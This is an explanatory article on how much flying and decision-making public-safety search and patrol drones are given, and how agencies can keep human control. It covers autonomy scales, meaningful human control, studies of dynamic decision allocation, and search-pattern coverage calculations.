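# Levels of autonomy for search and patrol drones: delegating the flying while keeping human control

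## Drones, crews and levels of autonomy

Police forces, fire services and rescue teams use drones to look at places that people on the ground cannot reach quickly or safely. For years a person steered nearly every flight by hand. Software now does much of that work. It holds the aircraft steady, flies it around obstacles, follows a route and, in some systems, also picks out people in the video.

A drone's level of autonomy is how much of a given task it does without human input. The level can differ between tasks in one flight, so an agency that buys an "autonomous" drone knows little about what the drone can do alone until it learns which tasks the word covers.

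### The system and its crew

*Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety* (Sheh, Harriss and Geappen), a paper linked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the aircraft from everything that supports it, including the antennas, the control unit and the communications network. When the operator pushes a stick forward, an onboard autopilot calculates how fast to spin each motor, correcting for wind, worn parts and the weight of any accessories. A camera films in daylight, and many drones also carry a thermal camera, which shows warm bodies against cooler ground. A data link carries commands to the aircraft and sends video, position and heading back to a control station, which may be a handheld controller with two joysticks or a desk in a command centre.

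The communication link between operator and drone limits what the operator can do. Most public-safety drones share radio bands with civilian traffic, though some newer ones connect through mobile phone networks. If the link has a long delay, the operator's correction may arrive too late. Sheh and colleagues note that the aircraft must then handle some surprises on its own, such as an animal wandering onto the landing spot. An agency may therefore have to delegate to the drone a task it would rather leave to the operator.

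Three crew roles are common. The pilot is responsible for the flight. The camera operator, often called the payload operator or mission specialist, points the camera and studies the picture. The incident commander runs the whole response, in which the drone is one resource, and decides what people on the ground should do.

One person often fills more than one of these roles. In an early account of the police drone programme in Chula Vista, California, hosted by the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI), the remote pilot also managed the incident and directed resources. By contrast, Sgt. Yancy Graves, who runs the Dallas programme, says in Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* that the pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." The Dallas pilots do choose which emergency calls the drones attend, though. "Operator" is a convenient word for the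 person who directs or supervises the drone, whatever their job title.

### Search and patrol

Suppose a walker doesn't return from a day on the moors. The rescue team knows roughly where she set out and where she meant to go, and it sends a drone to look for her. The mission ends when somebody finds her, with or without the drone's help. Until then, the drone also helps when it covers ground without seeing her, because the team can send its people elsewhere.

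In *Called 911?*, Fernández describes a similar real search in St. Louis, Missouri. Police drones checked places that a missing boy was known to visit while officers searched on the ground, and one of those officers found him. The police said the drones freed officers to look in other places, which is plausible, though a single case cannot show how much time they saved.

A patrol has no such end. A fire service might watch 12 kilometres of forest edge on dry afternoons, using a drone that flies a lap in 20 minutes at 10 metres per second. If the drone starts one lap an hour, a fire that breaks out just after the camera passes can burn for almost an hour before the camera returns. A patrol crew therefore wants short gaps between visits, whereas a search crew wants the best chance of finding one person in the time available. Repetition also makes mistakes more disruptive. One false alarm per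 lap would be a nuisance in a search, but on a patrol of eight laps a day it adds up to 240 interruptions in a 30-day month.

### Drones as first responders

The best-known use of police drones in 2026 is a third kind of mission, drone as first responder, in which an agency keeps drones at fixed stations, usually on rooftops, and sends them to emergency calls. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a technology brief from a test centre with ties to the US Department of Justice, divides the work into five stages: staff review incoming calls and judge whether a drone would help and could fly safely; they launch the drone; they watch the scene and pass on what they see; the drone returns to recharge; and staff file a record of the flight.

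Programmes differ most in how they launch drones. A pilot may stand beside the aircraft or control it from a distant desk, or a sensor such as a gunshot detector may trigger the launch with very little human involvement. Miami Beach police are trying a system in which an officer's body camera broadcasts its position and a drone takes off and flies there without manual steering. People still fly most of the department's missions by hand, according to CJTTEC.

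Dallas is closer to the usual arrangement. Police1 describes eight docks on fire station roofs, each covering a radius of two miles (about 3.2 kilometres), and pilots in the city's real-time crime centre who read incoming calls and decide when to launch. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would take a little over three and a half minutes to reach the edge of its area. CJTTEC lists an advertised flight time of 40 minutes for one common model, the Skydio X10. An X10 that flew to the edge and back at that speed, and kept a fifth of its battery in reserve, would have about 25 minutes over the scene.

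Such flights usually go beyond visual line of sight, meaning that nobody on the ground watches the aircraft directly, and in the United States they need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA simplified its application process in April 2025, and its *Drone Debrief* counts more than 950 drone waivers in the next eight months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of police drones, found in federal records that over 1,000 public-safety agencies held the necessary waivers by February 2026. Some of these agencies have yet to launch a programme, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of use. CJTTEC, writing after the rule change, put the number of working programmes at only several dozen and said nobody knew the exact total.

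The average response time of about 97 seconds reported by the Chula Vista Police Department (2026) covers only the flights on which the drone arrived before patrol officers, so it leaves out the slower flights. The drone arrived first on 17,170 of the more than 25,000 missions the programme had flown by 8 May 2026, or roughly 69%.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial that the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes the trial. Across 652 deployments, the median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call for drones and 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. Much of that gap is probably because the pilots listen to emergency calls live and can launch before a dispatcher has processed them. Fernández reports a smaller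 gain from the published research, which also covered Philadelphia. The drones helped most on calls such as a theft in progress, where arrivals were about two minutes faster than usual. The researchers could not say whether the gain was worth the money and the loss of privacy.

Only some of this carries over to search and patrol. A first-responder drone flies to an address it has been given, whereas a search drone has to find the right place. CJTTEC lists search and rescue among the jobs that local pilots fly by hand from the field. The Chula Vista Police Department says it does not use its first-responder drones for patrol, and Montgomery County has publicly made the same commitment.

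### A scale of levels, and four functions to apply it to

The standard scale for describing delegation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles for jobs that included searching and recovering objects. The scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. The table uses the wording that became usual after 2000 and applies it to one small decision from the search on the moors: whether the drone should leave its route to look at a warm spot at the edge of the thermal picture.

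| Level | What the machine does | The warm spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator notices the spot and steers towards it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every possible detour |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two or three detours |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes one detour |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The drone turns once the operator presses a button |
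| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone turns after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone turns and an alert appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The drone turns, and the operator learns of it by checking the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the software selects the event for a report | The drone turns, with an alert only if the spot resembles a person |
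| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | The drone turns, sends no message and accepts no override |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in practice because it reverses the effect of an operator's silence. If the operator is busy on the radio and doesn't respond, the drone does not take the detour at level 5 but does at level 6.

A single number is still too coarse to describe a machine's autonomy. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the machine's work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They proposed that designers choose the levels by first considering the effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, over-trust in the machine and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how bad the consequences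 of a wrong action would be.

A call in Fairfax County, Virginia, shows how much the level of autonomy can differ among the four functions. In WTOP News' *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026), the county's police chief describes a report of a man with a bow and arrow near a shopping mall. A drone reached him in 57 seconds. Its software can avoid buildings and trees without help, so the level is high for acting, at least for flying. The level for gathering information is mixed, because the camera streams continuously but an operator takes over at the scene. People handled the other two functions. Officers saw in the video that the man was in a mental health crisis and was holding a stick, and they downgraded the response. Another drone could have the reverse profile, with a pilot steering by hand while software marks every human shape in the thermal picture.

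Sheh and colleagues instead classify autonomy by the size of the job. Control autonomy covers steady flight and obstacle avoidance. Task autonomy covers a job such as following a moving object that the operator has marked. With mission autonomy, the system writes and revises the whole flight plan, as when a drone makes a rough 3D map of a crash site and then uses it to plan a second, closer pass. They also distinguish "automation" from "autonomy". A typical grid-pattern feature is automation, because it runs stored commands and generally stops if it meets strong wind or an unexpected obstacle.

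Vendors and researchers often adapt the levels that SAE International wrote for self-driving cars, in which Level 5 means full automation. A vendor could claim Level 5 for a drone with quite modest abilities if it only has to hover at one fixed point, by day, in good weather and with a clear path. A level in a brochure is therefore meaningful only together with the task and conditions it applies to.

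### In, on and off the loop

A coarser classification sorts systems by the person's place in the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take the action until a person orders or approves it (levels 1 to 5). With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in (roughly levels 6 and 7). With a human off the loop, nobody can step in before the action takes effect. Levels 8 to 10 tend toward this, though an operator watching closely at level 8 might still catch a mistake. These labels also apply to individual functions. The Fairfax operator was on the loop for obstacle avoidance, while officers were in the loop for the police response.

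Being on the loop is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while the machine carries out the actions. In the ordinary drone case, which Schneider and Wildermuth describe in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, the pilot sets a destination and leaves low-level control to the autopilot. This spares the pilot the constant steering and video-watching that full remote control requires.

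It also creates a job in which operators have, in the words of the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do." They can lose track of what the machine is doing and then struggle when they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. One proposed remedy is to avoid handing over whole tasks. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task as a way of keeping the operator involved. It is easier to say where a watching operator sits in the loop than whether that person has meaningful human control, in the sense that the system responds to relevant human reasons and somebody can answer for what it does.

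### Measuring workload and awareness

Workload is the demand a task puts on the operator. The usual measure is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a flight, the operator rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance (where a high score means the operator felt the task went badly). In the full version, the operator also picks the item that contributed more to the workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. An item's weight is the number of times the operator picked it.

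Say an operator on the moorland search gives these answers:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 870 |

The weighted score is 870 divided by 15, or 58. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average, which here is 270 divided by 6, or 45. Because the same person on the same flight can get either score, anyone comparing two studies has to check which version each one used.

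A secondary task measures workload during the flight, whereas a questionnaire records afterwards how the work felt. The researcher adds a small extra job, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and tells the operator to put the drone first. If the operator responds in half a second when idle but takes 1.2 seconds while steering by hand, the difference suggests how much attention the flying takes up. Because the extra job adds to the workload, it is best kept to exercises and simulators. In a live emergency, researchers can use the delay in answering ordinary radio calls as a rough substitute.

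Neither measure shows whether the operator has situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. To test this, a researcher can freeze a simulated mission without warning, blank the screens and ask where the aircraft is, whether the battery level means it must turn back soon, and which part of the moor it will reach in two minutes. An operator who gets six of eight such questions right scores 75%. A real flight can't be paused, so in field exercises an observer asks the questions while the aircraft is flying and notes how long each answer takes.

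An agency needs both kinds of measure because a low workload score may come from an operator who has the mission under control or from one who has stopped following it.

### Three ways to delegate the route

In waypoint flying, the operator chooses either a set of positions, usually with heights, or a fixed search pattern such as parallel tracks, and the autopilot flies the route. With an optimised path, the operator sets a goal and limits, and software computes the route that best achieves the goal within those limits, for example the one with the highest chance of finding the missing walker within the flight time. In autonomous search, the drone's software decides during the flight where to look next and how to react to what it detects.

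## Deciding which decisions stay with people

Before an agency chooses between waypoint flying, optimised paths and autonomous search, it has to list the decisions in a mission and settle who makes each one. The search on the moors involves at least six: where to search, which route to fly, how high to fly, what to do when the software reports a possible person, whether to follow somebody, and when to stop. A crew might let software choose the height but refuse to let it end the search. An agency that buys a "level 6" drone without making this list settles all six decisions at once, mostly unintentionally.

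### The case against one level for the whole aircraft

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and called them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process." Its main complaint was that the scales focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. Developers were asking how to get a vehicle to the next level when they should have asked what its crew needed. The board blamed this habit for brittle designs that do well in expected conditions but need extra staff when something unforeseen happens.

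The board also objected that a scale can make it seem that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission, even though the division of work can change between take-off, search and landing. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) also reject a single ordered scale, partly because it lacks context.

Even so, the board thought the military was underusing several proven automated functions, including waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return when the radio link fails. It wanted designers to assign each function openly to a person or a computer in each phase, with separate assignments for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander.

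Sheridan's levels are still useful for describing a single decision, because they distinguish approval from veto, which general talk of "collaboration" does not. The board notes that the levels began as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given moment, and that problems began when others read them as a roadmap. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020) add in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* that vehicles can't be compared fairly without some common standard, though this doesn't show that a single number would be enough.

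Work on autonomous weapons offers a way to combine the two positions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme of if-then rules. The "if" part of each rule states the mission, where it takes place and how the system will carry it out, and the "then" part states what human control those circumstances require. A scale can supply the wording for the "then" part, as long as the "if" part names one task in one setting.

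### What makes control meaningful

Giving a decision to a person does not guarantee that the person controls it. An operator who reflexively presses "approve" whenever a light comes on still counts as being in the loop, but contributes nothing to the decision.

Diplomats and campaigners ran into this problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, list the worries behind it: robots may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, it may be wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and after an unlawful killing there may be nobody a court can fairly hold responsible. The campaign group Article 36 responded with the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible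 for them. The principle was popular, but it gave engineers very little to work from because its supporters had no detailed theory of what such control consisted of.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the theory, hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is properly their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, and still be unable to do it. We excuse them because their decision process does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to people and machines acting together, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

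- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues spell out that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

A drone can meet both conditions without a person approving every action, even if it flies itself for 20 minutes. Having an operator approve every turn does not guarantee that it meets either one.

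### A wood that the drone skips

Suppose the rescue team's drone has 24 minutes of searching time, and the planning software has divided the moor into areas that each take 8 minutes to cover. Three of the areas are open slopes. There is a 10% chance that the walker is on each slope, and the camera would spot her there 80% of the time, so searching one slope gives an 8% chance of finding her. There is a 15% chance that she is in a small wood, but branches hide the ground and the camera would spot her only 20% of the time, so searching the wood gives a 3% chance. The software sends the drone over the three slopes, for a combined 24% chance of finding her. Replacing one slope with the wood would cut that to 19%.

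The arithmetic is right, but the drone has skipped the wood, the most likely place on the list. If the flight finds nothing, the chance that she is in the wood rises to about 20% (15 divided by the remaining 76). Whether it was sensible to skip the wood depends on whether anyone sends people in on foot.

A team can test tracking by changing the reasons or the facts and checking whether the route changes. Suppose her sister phones to say that she hates open ground in a wind and would head for trees. The team now puts the wood at 45%, which makes it worth 9%, while each slope drops to about 5%, so the wood should come first. If the crew can enter the new estimate and the software replans, the system tracks that reason. If the software works only from terrain and distance, the drone flies the same three slopes as before and the system fails the test, even if its original route looked good.

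Now suppose it is January and the trees are bare. The camera would spot her in the wood 60% of the time, so the wood is again worth 9%, more than a slope, even without the phone call. Software that applies a fixed 20% to everything the map labels "woodland" would undervalue it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar failure in an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence of tracking.

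Tracing requires at least one person who understands both why the software skipped the wood and how much the wood matters to this search. Suppose the 20% is a default that an engineer at the manufacturer chose after tests in dense spruce. The engineer understands the figure but has never heard of this walker. The incident commander knows how much the wood matters but doesn't know that the software gives woods a lower score, so neither of them meets the condition. The commander could meet it with a screen that lists every skipped area before take-off, with the chance that the walker is there and the chance that the camera would see her.

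Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. In the same way, a commander who never asked how the software treats woodland can't plead ignorance afterwards, provided there was a way to find out. If the product made checking impossible, responsibility moves up the chain to its designers, who have a duty to let users make such checks. (How blame in practice tends to land on the nearest operator is a separate problem.)

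The theory is unclear about which reasons a system must respond to. Suppose the commander knowingly leaves the wood out of the search to save on overtime. The system does what a responsible person wants, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. Yet they also require it to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and saving on overtime hardly seems to be one when a life is at stake. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, says the theory fails to separate the reasons that move people from the reasons that ought to move them, and reports an argument that tracing alone should settle who is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to clear up an ambiguity in the framework. An agency can avoid most of the dispute by writing down beforehand which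 reasons count in a search.

### Four properties that a crew can check

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues thought the two conditions were too abstract to design from, so they proposed four properties that are more practical. They developed these properties through discussion across several disciplines and illustrated them with self-driving cars and automated hiring, so applying them to drones here is an extension of their work.

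A system should have an explicit moral operating domain, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, the planning software can drop any area from a route, but the agency might let it reorder areas freely and require the commander's agreement before it drops one with more than a 10% chance of containing the walker. Dropping the wood, at 15%, would need the commander's agreement.

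People's understanding of the situation also needs to be compatible with the software's model of it. An operator who sees the wood shaded grey on the map may think the missing person probably isn't there, when the software's figures mean that the camera probably wouldn't see her there. That misunderstanding could keep the ground team out of the wood as well, which would be worse than only the drone skipping it.

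The property agencies are most likely to get wrong is the balance between responsibility, authority and ability. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they can use. Suppose an operator can redirect the drone with a button, but learns that its plan skips a wood only when 2 minutes of searching time remain. Searching the wood takes 8 minutes, so she has the authority to search it but not the ability. A better button would not help, so the system should show her the skipped wood before take-off.

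Finally, there should be explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. When a commander accepts a route, she should know that she is answerable for its gaps, and anyone who later reviews the search should be able to find out who accepted the skip and on what figures. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. For a drone crew, the link could be as little as one line in the flight log.

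### Letting the machine pass on the hard decisions

The weakness of a fixed list of assignments is that the same decision can be trivial in one flight and grave in the next. Researchers have therefore proposed dynamic task allocation, in which the machine takes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a person, who can also take back any decision at any time. This is appealing partly because recognising a hard choice should be easier for software than making one.

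van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried the idea on seven health professionals in the Netherlands. Each sorted simulated pandemic patients into intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment. They handled a set of 16 patients alone and then worked through three arrangements. In one, the software only gave advice. In another it allocated decisions dynamically, and handed over the choice when two patients had equal scores and only one bed was left. In the last it made every decision by itself, following values that the professional had stated in a questionnaire beforehand.

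The professionals felt most in control when the system only gave advice. The paper's counts of who preferred which arrangement vary between passages, but six of the seven liked the fully autonomous one least, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule it. Setting the values in advance did not make any of them feel in control, so an agency that plans to control a search drone mainly through its settings may find that its staff don't feel in control either.

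The professionals liked the speed of dynamic allocation and the option to overrule the software. Five of them, however, struggled to keep an overview, because each bed the software filled left one fewer for the patients they still had to place. The same problem would arise on the moor, where a "routine" detour over an open slope uses battery that the operator may want for the wood. Small decisions are therefore routine only if they don't restrict the operator's larger ones.

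Because of time pressure, the professionals also rarely read the software's explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Some relied on the software more than on their own judgement. Seven people doing one task can't show how common these problems are, and because everyone used the arrangements in the same order, practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

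*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a larger experiment that was closer to rescue work. Seventy-two participants each supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other, as the robots searched a burning building of 14 offices for victims. The searches involved four kinds of decision, including whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send firefighters inside. The robots rated the moral sensitivity of each decision on a scale from 0 to 6.

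The ratings came from formulas the researchers fitted to a survey of 54 people. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a victim, the formula starts at 6.47. It subtracts 0.05 for each minute the building can still stand, 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. If the building will stand for 40 more minutes, the temperature is above the limit, and the victim is far from the source, the rating is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. If the temperature were below the limit, the rating would be 2.56.

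The survey also asked how comfortable people were with a machine making each decision, and on average comfort turned to discomfort at a rating of 4.2. The researchers set a cautious robot to hand over decisions rated above 3.5 to the participant, and a more autonomous robot to hand over only those rated above 5.0. For a decision rated 4.47, the cautious robot asks the participant, while the more autonomous one decides by itself, even though people in the survey would tend to be uneasy about that. Both robots make a decision rated 2.56 themselves.

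| Result | Cautious robot (hands over above 3.5) | More autonomous robot (hands over above 5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that it gave to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Average score for meaningful human control, out of 100 | 51 | 47 |
| Preferred by, among the 38 participants who noticed a difference | 22 | 11 |

Participants also put more moral trust in the cautious robot and overrode its allocations less often. They rated the two robots about equally competent.

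These results favour keeping people involved, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The control score combines questionnaires, knowledge questions and logged behaviour, and a 2024 focus group on firefighting robots helped shape it. The 4-point gap is small, and the scoring probably produces some of it. Participants got full marks for interaction with the cautious robot by leaving its allocations alone, but had to step in at the right moments to get full marks with the other robot. Only 22 of the 72 participants expressed the reported preference. Nearly half never noticed that the robots differed, and 5 of the 38 who did had no preference.

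How often participants overruled the robot matters more for drones. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision rated between 4.2 and 5.0, which should have gone to a person by the researchers' standard, participants took it back only 27% of the time.

The robot showed one group of participants only the rating, another how much each factor had contributed to it, and another the possible consequences of each option. Those who saw consequences took more decisions back, especially the sensitive ones, although their overall control scores were not measurably higher. "If the drone skips the wood, nobody will have searched the most likely area" is probably a better message for a commander than a bar chart of terrain factors. The participants came from a university and the researchers' own contacts, and most were between 25 and 34, so experienced incident commanders might behave differently.

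The most serious objection to dynamic allocation is that the machine must first recognise which decisions are sensitive. Van der Waa and colleagues state this as a requirement of the design. If the software's model of human values is not accurate enough, it will make sensitive decisions it was not built to make, and if its explanations are also poor, people won't be able to tell that it has done so. Both experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers had worked out in advance where the hard choices would arise.

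The skipped wood shows how hard it could be to recognize a sensitive decision in a real search. The planning software adds up the value of each possible route and picks the one with the highest total, which leaves out the wood. It never evaluates whether to abandon the wood, so a program that monitors for sensitive decisions would have to detect one that no programmer wrote as a decision.

An agency is therefore safer if it assigns most decisions in advance and adds a few simple triggers that its crews can check, such as the 10% rule for skipped areas. Even that rule depends on an accurate map. If the software had wrongly given the wood a 5% chance, the rule would not have applied, which is a reason for a person to approve the map before anyone uses it to plan a route.

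### Who proposes, who approves and who can veto

The tables below cover the six decisions for the missing walker and for the fire service's forest patrol. The assignments are illustrative and don't come from a police or rescue standard. An agency would change them to suit its staff, law and aircraft. "Nobody" under "Approves" means the drone acts without waiting for a person.

**Search for the missing walker**

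| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Can veto | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Planning software and search team | Incident commander | Operator, on flight safety | An area left off the map gets no search, and relatives may know things that the software lacks |
| Route | Planning software | Operator, plus the commander if it skips an area with more than a 10% chance | Incident commander | Ordering areas is arithmetic, but a gap changes what the ground teams must do |
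| Height | Flight software | Nobody, within limits that the operator has set | Operator | Rough ground calls for constant small changes |
| Reaction to an alert | Detection software | Nobody for a one-minute look, up to five per flight; operator for anything longer | Operator, within ten seconds | A missed sighting costs far more than a wasted minute |
| Following a person | Detection software or operator | Operator | Incident commander | The drone stops searching while it follows, and this may be a different walker |
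| Ending the search | Operator, with a record of what the drone covered | Incident commander | Senior officer responsible for the case | A mistake could cost her life, and the drone has only part of the evidence |

**Patrol of the forest edge**

| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Can veto | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol area | Fire service planning staff | Duty officer | Operator, on flight safety | The camera passes the same homes on every lap |
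| Route | Planning software | Duty officer, once for the season | Operator, on any lap | An error in the route repeats on every lap |
| Height | Flight software | Nobody, above a minimum that the duty officer has set | Operator | A lower flight films more of people's gardens |
| Reaction to an alert | Detection software | Nobody for smoke or flame; operator for a person | Operator | A fire grows while the drone waits, but most people near a forest are out for a walk |
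| Following a person | Operator only | Duty officer, with a recorded reason | Operator | Nobody on the forest edge has asked to be found |
| Ending the patrol | Flight software, for wind or low battery | Operator for one lap; duty officer for the day | Nobody, if safety is the reason | Cancelling one lap stretches the gap between visits from one hour to two |

On the ten-level scale, the search drone is at level 7 for height, level 6 for a short look at an alert, level 5 for its route and level 1 for ending the search. The same aircraft on patrol would need different settings, most obviously for following people. In the search, software may suggest following somebody, because that person may be in danger and want to be rescued. On patrol, only the operator may suggest it, and a second person has to agree.

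An agency can estimate how some of the cells in the table would affect the search. Five one-minute looks would use 5 of the drone's 24 minutes. Each minute over the open slopes adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of finding the walker, so the allowance takes away at most 5 of the 24 points the flight could add. That is a small loss if the detection software is good. If the software mostly reports sheep, the crew should lower the cap or require approval for every look. Experiments are needed to compare how well operators use vetoes and approvals, but the table shows who needs the information and when. For instance, the incident commander's veto over the route is of little use unless she sees the route before the drone takes off.

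## Flying waypoints and fixed search patterns

Waypoint flight, in which the autopilot follows a route fixed before take-off, is the most modest of the three ways to delegate a route.

### From the operator's plan to the autopilot

Duke University's *Interface Overview* describes a tablet app, built by researchers for an experiment, that shows the basic procedure. The operator presses on a map to place a waypoint and sets its height. The app joins the waypoints in the order the operator placed them. One button starts the flight, and another makes the drone stop and hold its position. In the air, the autopilot repeatedly compares the drone's position with the next waypoint, sets a direction and speed, and switches to the following waypoint once the drone is close enough.

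Placing dozens of waypoints by hand would take too long in a search, so planning software generates them. Reagan (2018), in *Drone Software Firm Teams Up with Experts to Make Searches Easier*, describes a program that calculates the heading and track spacing from the height the operator enters. Arbeit's method, in *Adaptation and Automation of Search and Rescue Patterns*, also accounts for the target's size and fits standard patterns to an area of any shape.

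The operator still draws the boundary, chooses the height, watches the picture and judges whether a warm spot is a person or a sheep. If something needs a closer look, the operator pauses the plan and usually flies by hand. The Duke app has an "inspection mode" for this, which replaces the map with live video and a pair of joysticks.

### Choosing a pattern

With parallel tracks, the drone flies back and forth in straight lines, as if mowing a lawn. This pattern suits searches where the team knows roughly where the missing person is but has no reason to favour one part of the area. Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's volunteer auxiliary, recommends parallel tracks for large, fairly level areas. It also advises crews to program the tracks, because flying them by hand leaves uneven overlaps.

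An expanding square search starts at the most likely point and works outwards. In the U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary's *Expanding Square Search*, every turn is 90 degrees to the right, and every second leg is one track spacing longer. With tracks 55 metres apart, the first eight legs are 55, 55, 110, 110, 165, 165, 220 and 220 metres. A drone flying these 1.1 kilometres at 8 metres per second covers everything within about 80 metres of the starting point in a little over two minutes. If it flew parallel tracks from one corner of a 1-kilometre square, it would take about 20 minutes to reach the middle. The expanding square is the better choice when the team has good evidence for the starting point, such as the walker's rucksack, but not when the starting point is a guess.

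A spiral is the round version, with a radius that grows by one track spacing per turn. Its length is roughly the area divided by the spacing, or about 2.3 kilometres for a circle 200 metres in radius. The drone doesn't have to slow for corners, but circles fit together badly, so a spiral suits a single spot better than a large area divided among several crews.

The direction of flight matters too, because a tree that hides someone from the south may not hide them from the north. Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* sets out six patterns that differ mainly in how many directions the camera looks from. For a hut or a campfire, Norwegian police pilots fly a sector search of nine 60-metre legs, forming three triangles that meet at the point of interest. At 3 metres per second, the search takes three to four minutes and shows the ground around that point from at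 least three directions. Penn State Electro-Optic Center's *Aircraft Search Patterns* (2022) describes the same trade-off for larger aircraft: a racetrack circuit covers more ground, while a figure-eight shows each patch from several angles.

### The time it takes to cover a square kilometre

A downward-facing camera covers a strip whose width is twice the camera's height multiplied by the tangent of half the field of view. At 60 metres, with a 60-degree field of view, that is 2 × 60 × tan 30°, or about 69 metres. If neighbouring strips overlap by 20%, the tracks are about 55 metres apart.

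The first track covers a strip 69 metres wide across a 1-kilometre square, and each further track adds 55 metres, so the drone needs 18 tracks. The tracks total 18 kilometres, and the 17 short crossings between them add almost another kilometre. At 8 metres per second, flying 19 kilometres takes about 39 minutes.

Many drones can't do this on one battery. The 24 minutes of searching time in the moorland example would cover about 11 of the 18 tracks.

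Eight metres per second is also fast for someone watching live video. Nilsen recommends 2 to 5 metres per second, depending on the vegetation and thermal conditions, and Civil Air Patrol recommends 12 miles per hour (about 5.4 metres per second). The table therefore gives times for two speeds. It compares the 60-metre flight with one at half the height and with the Norwegian starting point, which uses a greater height and a narrower lens. The figures for detail assume a thermal image 640 pixels wide.

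| | 60 m high, 60° view | 30 m high, 60° view | 100 m high, 33° view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of strip | 69 m | 35 m | 60 m |
| Distance between tracks | 55 m | 28 m | 50 m |
| Tracks for 1 km² | 18 | 36 | 20 |
| Length of flight | 19 km | 37 km | 21 km |
| Time at 8 m/s | 39 min | 77 min | 44 min |
| Time at 5 m/s | 63 min | 123 min | 70 min |
| Ground per pixel | 11 cm | 5 cm | 9 cm |

Halving the height roughly doubles the flying time and puts four times as many pixels on the missing person. Shoulders half a metre wide span about five pixels from a height of 60 metres and nine from 30. Nilsen's suggested set-up gives five or six pixels across the shoulders, so flying lower is probably worth the extra time only where the person may be partly hidden or the thermal contrast is poor.

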